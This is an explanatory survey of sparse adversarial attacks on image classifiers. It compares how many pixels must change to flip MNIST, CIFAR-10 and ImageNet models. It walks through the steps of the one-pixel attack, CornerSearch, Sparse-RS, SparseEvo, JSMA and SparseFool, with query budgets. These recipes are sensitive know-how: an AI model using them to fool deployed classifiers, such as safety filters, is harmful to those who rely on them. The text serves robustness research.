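# How many pixels must change to flip an image classifier, across datasets and input sizes

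## What it means to count the pixels that flip a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or the digit 7. The network receives each pixel of a greyscale image as one number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and each pixel of a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. From these numbers it computes one score per class, usually called a logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks also apply a function called the softmax to the logits. As Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the softmax turns them into numbers that sum to 1 and that people treat as probabilities. It keeps the classes in the same order, so it does not change the label.

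An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it as before. Most research concerns dense changes, which alter every pixel very slightly. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large classifier for photographs, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. In a sparse change, the attacker can give a handful of pixels any colour but leaves the rest of the image alone.

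Those few pixels are often easy to see. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) includes a photograph in which the changed pixels stand out even though they make up only 0.04% of the image. But *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised the altered images as long as fewer than 5.61% of the pixels had changed. In a 28 by 28 image that is 44 pixels, so if a classifier changes its answer after five, the classifier is at fault.

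### The problem stated formally

An attacker flips a label by pushing the margin below zero. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a frog scores 6.1 for "frog" and 4.0 for "cat", the next-highest class, the margin is 2.1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces one of the newest pixel attacks, also defines success as a margin below zero.

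Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $m(x')$ for the margin. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad m(x')<0 \quad \text{and every value of } x' \text{ lies between 0 and 1.}$$

The expression $\|x'-x\|_0$ is the L0 norm of the perturbation, which is the number of its nonzero entries. (It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but the count stays the same.) A pixel that gets slightly darker counts as much as one that goes from black to white, so an attacker has no reason to keep each change small.

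The last condition, on the valid range, greatly affects the result. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports a test of a method that ignores it. On VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, the method flipped almost 100% of the images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels. However, some of the new values were brighter than white or darker than black, which an image file cannot hold. When the researchers clipped these values to the valid range, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

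Papers differ on what counts as a flip. Croce and Hein require the new label to differ from the classifier's original one, while Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, require it to differ from the correct one. These definitions give different results only for images the classifier already got wrong, where the second gives a minimum of zero. Some attacks are targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For the same image, the untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minimums. Counts here are untargeted unless otherwise noted.

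### Pixels, input values and shares of an image

In colour images the word "entry" is ambiguous, and the literature uses it for both a whole pixel and a single channel value. Suppose an attack changes one pixel from pure red, (1, 0, 0), to white, (1, 1, 1), and another from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to black, (0, 0, 0). The pixel count is 2, but the feature count is 5, because the attack changed the green and blue values of the first pixel and all three values of the second.

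Carlini and Wagner count pixels because they see little sense in an attacker who can change one colour channel but not another, though they relax this rule when comparing their attack with others that count differently. Croce and Hein also count a pixel once if any of its channels changes. Cinà and colleagues, by contrast, let every attack in their main comparison change individual input values. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an algorithm with separate modes for single values, whole pixels and groups.

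A feature count can't be converted exactly into a pixel count. In an RGB image, 30 changed features may lie in as few as 10 pixels or as many as 30. An attack that minimises the number of changed values can pick the most useful channel in any pixel, so I would expect the true pixel count to be nearer 30, but the published feature count isn't enough to confirm this. In greyscale images the two counts are equal, because each pixel has only one value.

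Nearly all the published counts come from three image datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, but most classifiers receive them at 224 by 224 pixels.

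| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Image size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Input values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| 1 pixel as a share | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.002% |
| 10 pixels as a share | 1.28% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| 1% of the image | about 8 pixels | about 10 pixels | about 502 pixels |

The same pixel count can be a very different fraction of an image. Fifty pixels are 4.9% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.1% of an ImageNet one. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are close in size, so any comparison between small and large images depends heavily on ImageNet, which also has a hundred times as many classes as either.

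### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

Finding the true minimum by trying every single pixel, then every pair, then every triple soon becomes impractical because there are too many combinations. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of five-pixel sets in a 28-by-28 image at about 2.4 trillion. The same formula gives roughly 2.6 × 10²¹ for an ImageNet picture, and the search would also have to cover all the possible colours for each set.

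A problem can be easy even when it has many possible combinations. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study the case where every input is either 0 or 1. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, they rank the inputs by how far flipping each one moves the score, then flip them in that order. The effects add, so the best five inputs to flip together are the top five in the ranking. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the top-ranked pixels are no longer guaranteed to be the best set.

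Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether at most $k$ flips can change the output is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common building block that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Their proof starts from a known hard problem, vertex cover. Given a set of points with lines between some of them, can one choose at most $k$ points so that every line touches a chosen point? The proof goes in three steps:

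1. Build a network with one input per point, whose output is 1 exactly when every line has at least one end switched on. ReLU units can do this because they can imitate the logical operations AND and NOT.
2. Feed it an "image" in which every input is 0. As long as there is at least one line, the output is 0.
3. Ask whether changing at most $k$ inputs can flip the output. The answer is yes exactly when $k$ points can cover all the lines.

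A fast method for finding the smallest change would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly. The construction also works when inputs can be shades of grey rather than only black or white, because a line with both ends still at zero keeps the output at 0 whatever values the other inputs take.

Ruan and colleagues also offer a proof of NP-hardness, but it only adds up the steps of a grid search, so it shows that this method is slow without ruling out faster ones. Even approximating the smallest change may be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest change, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about nine. But their theorem measures change by the L1 norm, the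 sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, so it does not apply directly to pixel counts.

These are worst-case results about networks that somebody could build, and a trained digit classifier may well be easier, but they explain why practical attacks use heuristics that don't guarantee finding the minimum. If an attack flips the label by changing seven pixels, anyone can verify this by running the classifier once. The result proves that the minimum is at most seven, but six pixels, or even one, might be enough. Every count that an attack produces is therefore an upper bound, and a lower bound requires a proof that no smaller change works. Carlini and Wagner warn that a weak attack yields an upper bound too loose to be useful. For a fixed model and image, better attacks can only lower the best known count.

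### What kind of attack, and what kind of average

Minimum-count attacks, such as SparseFool and σ-zero, search for the fewest changes that flip the label of each image. A fixed-budget attack tries to flip the label by changing at most $k$ pixels, where $k$ is set in advance. Its result is reported as a success rate, the share of images it flips, or as robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Because another attack might succeed where this one failed, robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the share of images that would withstand every possible attack with the same budget.

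A list of minimum counts also gives the success rate at any budget, and Cinà and colleagues report that rate at several budgets. Conversely, running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly with a growing $k$ finds the smallest $k$ at which it succeeds. Modas and colleagues did this with an earlier method, the one-pixel attack, starting at one pixel and raising the number until the label flipped.

Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which measure how the margin would respond to a tiny change in each input value. A black-box attack can only submit images and receive either the scores of all classes (score-based) or just the final label (decision-based). Access affects how quickly an attack finds a small set of pixels, and whether it finds one at all. But if changing seven pixels flips the label, the minimum for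 that image is at most seven, whatever access the attack had.

A paper has to summarize thousands of counts in one number. Suppose five images need 2, 3, 4, 6 and 85 pixels. The median, or middle value, is 4, but the mean is 20 because one image needs 85. The median can also include images on which the attack fails. Cinà and colleagues count each failure as infinity, which would make the mean infinite. If the attack failed on the fifth image, the median would still be 4. Modas and colleagues take the median over fooled images only, and Ruan and colleagues take the mean over a test set, so two published averages may differ even when the underlying counts are the same.

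How many pixels must change to flip a classifier on each of the three datasets? Does the share of pixels that must change shrink as images grow? And since nearly every published number is an upper bound from an imperfect search, how much lower might the true minimum be?

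## Counts found by searching without gradients

Without gradients, an attack has to find the pixels that matter by trial and error. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published one of the earliest such attacks on image classifiers in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In a first version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), they began by strongly changing one random pixel and checking the label. They then built on this idea with a greedy local search. Each round perturbs a few pixels in a small neighbourhood, measures how much each one lowers the probability of the correct class, and updates the image using these measurements as a rough substitute for the gradient.

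For CIFAR-10, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, list the local search as changing 33 pixels on Network in Network, a small classifier, and 30 on a version of VGG, with about 98% of images flipped in both cases. Croce and Hein quote a mean of 38.4 pixels for Network in Network on the same dataset, probably for a different variant of the classifier, and 17.6 pixels on MNIST. They also point out that any search that adds pixels step by step keeps any poor choices from its first rounds.

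### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues went to the other extreme and fixed the budget at a single pixel. They write a candidate change as five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel change therefore takes 15 numbers and a five-pixel change 25. To search over these numbers they use differential evolution, an optimisation method that keeps a population of candidates and combines them:

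1. Start with 400 random candidates.
2. For each one, make a "child" from three randomly chosen candidates, by adding half the difference between two of them to the third. If their horizontal coordinates are 10, 24 and 16, the child's pixel lies at 10 + 0.5 × (24 − 16) = 14. (The printed formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, presumably a slip, since the text calls it the usual one.)
3. Query the model with each child's pixel in place. The child replaces its parent if it does better, meaning that it lowers the probability of the true class or, in a targeted attack, raises that of the target.
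4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, which costs about 40,000 queries.

The share of CIFAR-10 images that one pixel could flip depended heavily on the test set.

| Network | Kaggle test set, differential evolution | Kaggle test set, random pixels | Original test set, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
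| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The often-quoted 68.36% in the paper's abstract is the mean of the first column. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, has its own CIFAR-10 test set of 300,000 images, in which Su and colleagues noticed rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with a few random bad pixels. They attacked every image they drew from this set, including those the network had misclassified, and treated the network's own label as the true one. A misclassified image therefore didn't automatically count as a success, but a network is usually less confident about such images, so changing one pixel flips the label more easily. On the original test set they attacked only correctly classified images. They also altered two of the three networks slightly between the experiments. Because so many things changed at once, the effect of each can't be determined from the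 figures.

The scoring method explains little of the gap. On the Kaggle images, the researchers ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as flipped if any attack worked. On the original images, they tried both this method and a direct untargeted attack, and the results differed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The original test set is better for comparison with other attacks because most later work also starts from correctly classified images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) did so too and kept the same search settings. Su and colleagues conclude in a table caption that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". That holds for the Kaggle set, but the table lists only 35.20% and 31.40%.

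Surprisingly, the random-pixel column shows that random changes flipped almost half of the Kaggle images on AllConv. That network must therefore have many sensitive pixels per image, while VGG-16 has few. The number of guesses this took is unclear, because the text gives 100 random changes per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another.

Raising the limit to three pixels flipped 86.53% of the Kaggle images, and raising it to five flipped 86.34%. The similar rates may not indicate a ceiling, because the paper is inconsistent about which network the five-pixel test used. According to the text, both tests used AllConv, but according to the table's caption, the five-pixel test used Network in Network. If the caption is correct, the difference between the rates doesn't isolate the effect of changing more pixels.

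The ImageNet test used only 150 images, at 227 by 227 pixels, and one model, AlexNet, an early photograph classifier. Changing one pixel flipped 16.04% of the images, or about 24. AlexNet labels only 57.26% of test images correctly, and the researchers don't mention removing the rest. The misclassified images can't have counted as automatic successes, though, or the rate would have been above 40%. The search ran for the same number of generations as on CIFAR-10 despite having 50 times as many positions to explore, so a longer search would probably have flipped more images.

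Differential evolution is still the standard tool for this problem. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that it dominates the 32 studies they reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*.

### Restoring pixels until the label flips back

The Pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced in a paper on robust MNIST classifiers, needs even less information because it uses only the final label. It works backwards from an image that the model already misclassifies. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes the procedure. An untargeted attack can start by adding black and white noise to the image until the label changes. The attack then picks one colour value at random and restores the original. If the model is still wrong, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes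 the change and tries another value.

If the attack restores changed pixels until restoring any one more would undo the flip, all the remaining changes are necessary to that particular solution. A different starting noise might lead to a smaller set, so Croce and Hein ran the attack with ten restarts. They tested it on Network in Network with the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, using only the classifier's predicted labels. It flipped 92.35% of the MNIST images with a median of 8 changed pixels, and all of the CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels each, with a median of 3.

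### Ranking every pixel: CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack uses the classifier's scores and tests pixels systematically. At every position, it tries eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. These are the corners of the colour cube, where each channel is either 0 or 1. For greyscale images, it tries only black and white. If any of these one-pixel changes flips the label, the attack stops with a count of one.

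Otherwise it ranks all the changes by how far they push the scores toward a wrong class. It makes a separate ranking for each wrong class as well as a general one, since a pixel that makes a frog look more like a cat may do nothing to help another that makes it look like a truck. Then it draws $k$ changes from the top $N$ places of a ranking and applies them together. The probability of drawing place $i$ is

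$$P(i)=\frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2}.$$

With $N = 100$, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the first place in the list and a 0.01% chance of picking the last, and 75% of draws come from the top half. The attack tries 1,000 such combinations per ranking at $k = 2$, then at $k = 3$, and so on, up to a limit of 50 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The random draws help because pixels interact, and a pixel ranked 40th may work better in combination than one ranked 4th. CornerSearch also never builds on an earlier choice, so it can't get stuck with a bad first pixel as the greedy local search can.

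On the same 1,000 images and networks as before, CornerSearch flipped 97.38% of the MNIST images with a median of 7 pixels and 99.56% of the CIFAR-10 images with a median of 2, the lowest medians in the researchers' comparison. The researchers also attacked ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. With a limit of 1,000 pixels, 93.26% of the 89 correctly classified images flipped, with a median of 50 pixels and a mean of 106.7. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the image, half the share that CIFAR-10 needed. But with only nine classes there are fewer wrong labels to flip to, so the full 1,000-class problem might well need fewer pixels.

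### Random swaps: Sparse-RS

CornerSearch needs thousands of queries just to make its rankings. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the rankings altogether. Theirs is a fixed-budget attack, and a very simple one:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
2. Swap some of them for untouched pixels with new random corner colours.
3. Query the model, and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
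4. Repeat until the margin is below zero or the queries run out.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search proceeds, following a fixed schedule. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it replaces about eight at a time at first and one at a time near the end. The large early steps find a promising region, which the smaller later steps refine.

For example, the frog picture has a margin of 2.1 over "cat" and a budget of five pixels, A to E. All the margins here are invented. With a budget this small, the schedule swaps one pixel at a time.

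| Query | Change | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D and E get random corner colours | 1.8 | Starting point |
| 2 | F replaces A | 2.0 | Undo |
| 3 | G replaces C | 0.9 | Keep |
| 4 | H replaces G | 1.3 | Undo |
| 5 | J replaces B | −0.2 | Keep: the label is now "cat" |

Changing five pixels is enough to flip the classifier on this image. However, Sparse-RS always changes as many pixels as its budget allows, so A, D and E, which have been in the set since the search began, may contribute nothing.

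Croce and colleagues drew 500 ImageNet validation images and attacked those that each model classified correctly. The table shows their untargeted results with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Pixels allowed | Model | Images flipped | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 (0.1%) | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 (0.3%) | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
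| 150 (0.3%) | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

The attack needed very little searching on VGG-16, with a median of 25 queries. For half of the images, a random scattering of 150 brightly coloured pixels and at most two dozen adjustments were enough. The minimum for most of these images must be well below 150 pixels, and it is probably well below 50, since nearly all of them also flipped at 50.

Sparse-RS does not use gradients, and they would not obviously have helped. In the same study, the best gradient attack that counted whole pixels left VGG-16 with a robust error of 87.0% at 50 pixels, compared with 98.2% for Sparse-RS. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it includes images the model already got wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to the problem being discrete. A gradient describes small, smooth changes, whereas a pixel is either in the set to be changed or not.

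The Sparse-RS tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST used defended models, so they give little evidence of how few pixels must change to flip a standard model. With 24 pixels, or 2.3% of a CIFAR-10 image, Sparse-RS produced robust errors of 85.7% and 81.0% on two adversarially trained networks. When it was limited to 24 single colour values instead of 24 whole pixels, the errors fell to 63.4% and 38.3%.

The MNIST tests of Sparse-RS used two classifiers by Schott and colleagues that label a digit by trying to reconstruct it. Each prediction takes so much computation that gradients are impractical, so Schott and colleagues had used Pointwise, which gave robust errors of 31% and 23% at 12 pixels. Sparse-RS reached 55% and 51% on the same classifiers, using 100 test images.

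### Counts at small query budgets

A company that offers a classifier online may charge for each query or block users who send thousands of similar images. Most later black-box work therefore focuses on reducing the number of queries rather than the number of changed pixels.

Like Pointwise, SparseEvo, by Vo and colleagues, is a label-only attack that starts from a noisy image the model gets wrong. It keeps ten candidates, each a string of zeros and ones that records whether each pixel comes from the original image or the noisy one. In each round it mixes two candidates at random, then resets to the original every changed pixel that the current best candidate lacks, along with a small fraction of the other changed pixels. The result replaces the worst candidate if it still fools the model and is closer to the original image than that candidate is.

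Vo and colleagues report medians as shares of the image, converted here to pixel counts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, SparseEvo needed to change about 5 pixels after 200 queries, and Pointwise about 8 after 500. On 200 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, SparseEvo needed to change about 40 pixels after 2,000 queries, and Pointwise about 60 after 5,000.

SparseEvo's medians did not improve beyond 500 queries on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on ImageNet, probably because of its design. Each new candidate can change only pixels that the best candidate already changes, so the set can only shrink, and the colours come from the starting noise. Once no smaller subset works, the search cannot improve, even if a different set of pixels would do better. A gradient attack in the same tests found such sets on ImageNet, with about 25 pixels.

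The count also depends on the type of network. Vo and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. On 100 ImageNet images, with 5,000 queries and about 100 changed pixels, ResNet-50 still classified 17% correctly and the transformer 35%. At about 200 pixels, these figures fell to 0% and 7%.

Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, tried to reduce both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. Their attack uses the model's output scores and starts with 24 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 or 150 on ImageNet. It can add 1 to a channel, subtract 1 or leave it alone. It ranks candidates that fool the model above those that don't. If two candidates both fool the model, the one with the smaller overall change ranks higher, and if neither does, the one with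 the lower loss ranks higher.

With 5,000 queries per image, the attack flipped 98.24% of 1,000 ImageNet images on MobileNet, a compact classifier, with a mean of 113 pixels, and 97.58% on ResNet-50 with a mean of 131. With 1,000 queries on a standard CIFAR-10 model, the means were 17.6 and 18.9 pixels. One is for the model alone and the other for the model with a defence, but the table's caption and the text seem inconsistent about which is which.

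Those counts are far above SparseEvo's, probably because of the settings. A new pixel drops out of the count only if all three of its channels stay unchanged. Williams and Li give each channel a 30% chance of staying unchanged, so this happens 2.7% of the time. The count therefore falls slowly from its starting value of 24, and the mean of 18 reflects that starting value more than it reflects the classifier.

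Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, returned to the score-based setting with a fixed budget, and on ImageNet their attack flipped more images than Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries. It has since become the usual benchmark. *GreedyPixel* (2025) used it as the baseline for attacks in which pixels may take any colour. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposed a defence that rescales the scores at random, and tested it against BruSLeAttack with budgets of 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 and 300 on ImageNet. The rescaling makes it hard for an attacker to tell whether a swap has lowered the margin, but it does not change which class scores highest. The smallest set of pixels that flips the label therefore stays the same, and an attack that uses only labels could still find it.

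One of the newest attacks, *STROKE* (2026), uses structured occlusions, which is a more restricted problem than a free choice of pixels.

### Forcing a chosen label

Targeted attacks need far more pixels and queries than untargeted ones.

On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack reached a given target class in only 3.56% to 6.00% of attempts, depending on the network. Requiring a target class raised SparseEvo's median from about 5 pixels to 26 on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries, and from about 40 to 381 on ImageNet, with 20,000 queries.

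The ImageNet figure is a loose bound, though. Croce and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target classes, and Sparse-RS succeeded on 95.6% of images with 150 pixels. Sparse-RS used the classifier's scores and could choose corner colours, while the targeted version of SparseEvo can only copy pixels from a photograph of the target class.

Sparse-RS needed far more queries to reach a chosen label than to cause any misclassification. With a budget of 150 pixels, its median rose from 49 to 6,960 queries on ResNet-50 and from 25 to 4,914 on VGG-16, a nearly 200-fold increase. In a test on 100 images, CornerSearch reached the chosen label on only 2% of images for ResNet-50 and 3% for VGG-16, with the same pixel budget and 450,000 queries.

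### How the number of queries grows with image size

CornerSearch starts by testing every pixel, which takes two queries per pixel in greyscale and eight in colour. That is 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet photograph. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it used 600,000 queries per ImageNet image, 60 times the limit for Sparse-RS, but flipped fewer images than Sparse-RS at 50 pixels.

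Pointwise has a similar problem. In a targeted attack, it starts from a photograph of the target class, so nearly all 150,528 colour values differ from the original. Each query restores at most one value, so 20,000 queries can restore only about 13% of them. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its channels are restored, and the chance of that is about 0.13³, or 0.2%. Nearly 99.8% of the pixels should therefore still be changed by then, and Vo and colleagues measured a median of 99.75%. That figure results from stopping the attack early and doesn't measure the model's robustness.

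Random search can avoid this growth under some conditions. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, of which $m$ are especially useful to change. The attack holds $k$ inputs and swaps one per query. Suppose $i$ of the $k$ are already useful ones. The next swap makes progress if it removes one of the $k-i$ others, which has probability $(k-i)/k$, and brings in one of the $m-i$ useful inputs still outside, which has probability $(m-i)/(d-k)$. The expected wait for this is one divided by the product of the two probabilities. Adding up the waits from $i = 0$ to $k-1$ gives the expected number of queries until all $k$ are useful:

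$$E[t_k]=(d-k)\,k\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}<(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}.$$

With 50,176 inputs, 5,000 of them useful, and a budget of 50, the bound is about 3,000 queries. If only 500 are useful, it rises to about 33,000. If the image and the number of useful inputs both double in size, the bound hardly changes. The number of queries this kind of search needs depends mainly on the fraction of pixels that are useful.

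Real networks aren't linear, and the label often flips before the attack has found the full set of useful pixels that the formula assumes it needs. The formula still fits the pattern in the Sparse-RS results. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet model can use any pixel that hurts the correct class or helps one of 999 others, and it took a median of 88 to 150 queries when allowed to change 50 pixels. A targeted attack has far fewer useful pixels to find, and it took thousands of queries even when allowed to change three times as many pixels.

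## Counts found by using the model's gradients

CornerSearch queries the model eight times for each pixel of a colour photograph before it can rank the pixels. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can rank them with far less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the margin for all 150,528 input values.

Gradients can be a poor guide for pixel attacks because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while the attacks make large ones. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a toy network with two inputs to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. But when either input was close to 0, the gradient was small. An attacker starting from the inputs (1, 0) would learn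 very little from the gradient about the second input, even though setting it to 1 flips the answer.

Some gradient attacks get around this by making one large change at a time and recomputing the gradient after each. Others start with a dense change that flips the label, then reduce the number of changed pixels.

### Two early attacks

Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists it among the methods that first found adversarial examples with few changed pixels. It is a targeted attack, and on MNIST it works as follows:

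1. For each pixel, compute how a small increase in brightness would change the score of the target class and the total score of all the other classes.
2. Search all pairs of pixels for those that together raise the target's score and lower the others'. Pick the pair with the largest product of the two effects.
3. Turn both pixels white and recompute the gradients.
4. Stop when the label becomes the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset limit.

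The attack uses pairs of pixels because very few single pixels pass the test in step 2. In the paper's example, one pixel has a gradient of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. The first fails because it also raises the other classes, and the second fails because it lowers the target. Their gradients sum to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

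These numbers make sense only for logits. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so if the target's gradient were 5, the other classes' gradients would have to sum to −5. Carlini and Wagner confirm that the attack normally uses logits.

On LeNet, an early digit classifier, JSMA reached the chosen digit in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. In the paper's opening grid of examples, the changes range from 2 to 108 pixels. These counts are higher than an untargeted attack would need, because the attacker had to reach a particular digit.

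The search over pairs also limits JSMA to small images. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but an ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion pairs of colour values. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction, from many changed pixels to few. Their L0 attack relies on another of their attacks, which looks for the smallest change in the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. That attack usually alters nearly every pixel by a little. The L0 attack repeats two steps:

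1. Run the L2 attack, letting it change only the pixels still on an allowed list. At first, the list contains every pixel.
2. Use the result to find pixels that hardly affect the classifier's output. Return them to their original values and strike them off the list.

When the L2 attack can no longer succeed with fewer pixels, the procedure returns the last set that worked. As with the Pointwise attack, the procedure can't shrink this set further, but a different set might be smaller.

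Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was the first published attack that could force a chosen label on ImageNet, and on undefended models it needed smaller changes than JSMA. It is slow because it reruns their L2 attack in every round. The L2 attack uses a constant to balance keeping the change small against flipping the label, and the right constant differs between images. In one set of tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of this constant with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack.

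### SparseFool: replacing the boundary with a flat one

If each input value is one dimension of a space, an image is a point in that space. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface on which two classes tie. Modas and colleagues cite earlier findings that this surface curves very little near typical images. Their attack, SparseFool, therefore replaces it with a flat plane, for which finding a small change is easy:

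1. Run DeepFool, an older attack that makes dense changes, to find a nearby image $x_B$ just across the boundary.
2. At $x_B$, compute the gradient of the new class's score minus the original class's score. This gives a weight $w_i$ for each input value. The plane consists of all images $x$ for which $w\cdot(x-x_B)=0$.
3. Take the value with the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and change it by just enough to reach the plane. The amount is $|w\cdot(x-x_B)|/|w_i|$.
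4. If the new value is darker than black or brighter than white, clip it to the valid range. Then leave it there and go on to the value with the next-largest weight.
5. Once the image reaches the plane, check the network's label. If it hasn't flipped, because the true boundary is curved, start again from the altered image.

In the following invented example, the image is 1.5 units short of the plane.

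| Value | Weight | Starts at | Change needed | Change after clipping | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 | +0.375 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | +0.367 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

SparseFool changes three values here, but raising C alone by 0.75, to 0.85, would also reach the boundary. SparseFool misses this solution because it minimises the L1 norm, the total amount of change, which is 0.55 for the three values and 0.75 for C alone. To minimise the count on a flat boundary, an attack would have to rank the values by weight multiplied by how far each can still move. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions are often not the sparsest, and say they accepted this to make the attack faster.

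One setting controls how far past the boundary the attack aims. A value of 1 means it aims exactly at the boundary, and higher values mean it aims further past. Higher values make the attack faster and more likely to succeed, but it then changes more pixels. Modas and colleagues used 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10, so a lower value might have reduced the CIFAR-10 counts.

*SparseFool: A Few Pixels Make a Big Difference* tested the SparseFool attack on all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 4,000 ImageNet images. The last column converts the paper's medians into pixels.

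| Dataset | Network | Images flipped | Median share of pixels | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.93% | 1.66% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 100% | 1.07% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 1.27% | 13 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 0.18% | 90 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100% | 0.23% | 115 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 100% | 0.29% | 146 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 100% | 0.14% | 125 |

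Of the four ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 requires changing the smallest share of pixels, but not the smallest number. According to Carlini and Wagner, it takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 pixels, so 0.14% is about 125 pixels. The same share of a 224 by 224 image would be about 70.

The solver selects one colour value at a time and gives no priority to values in pixels it has already changed. An attack that selects whole pixels could therefore change fewer pixels.

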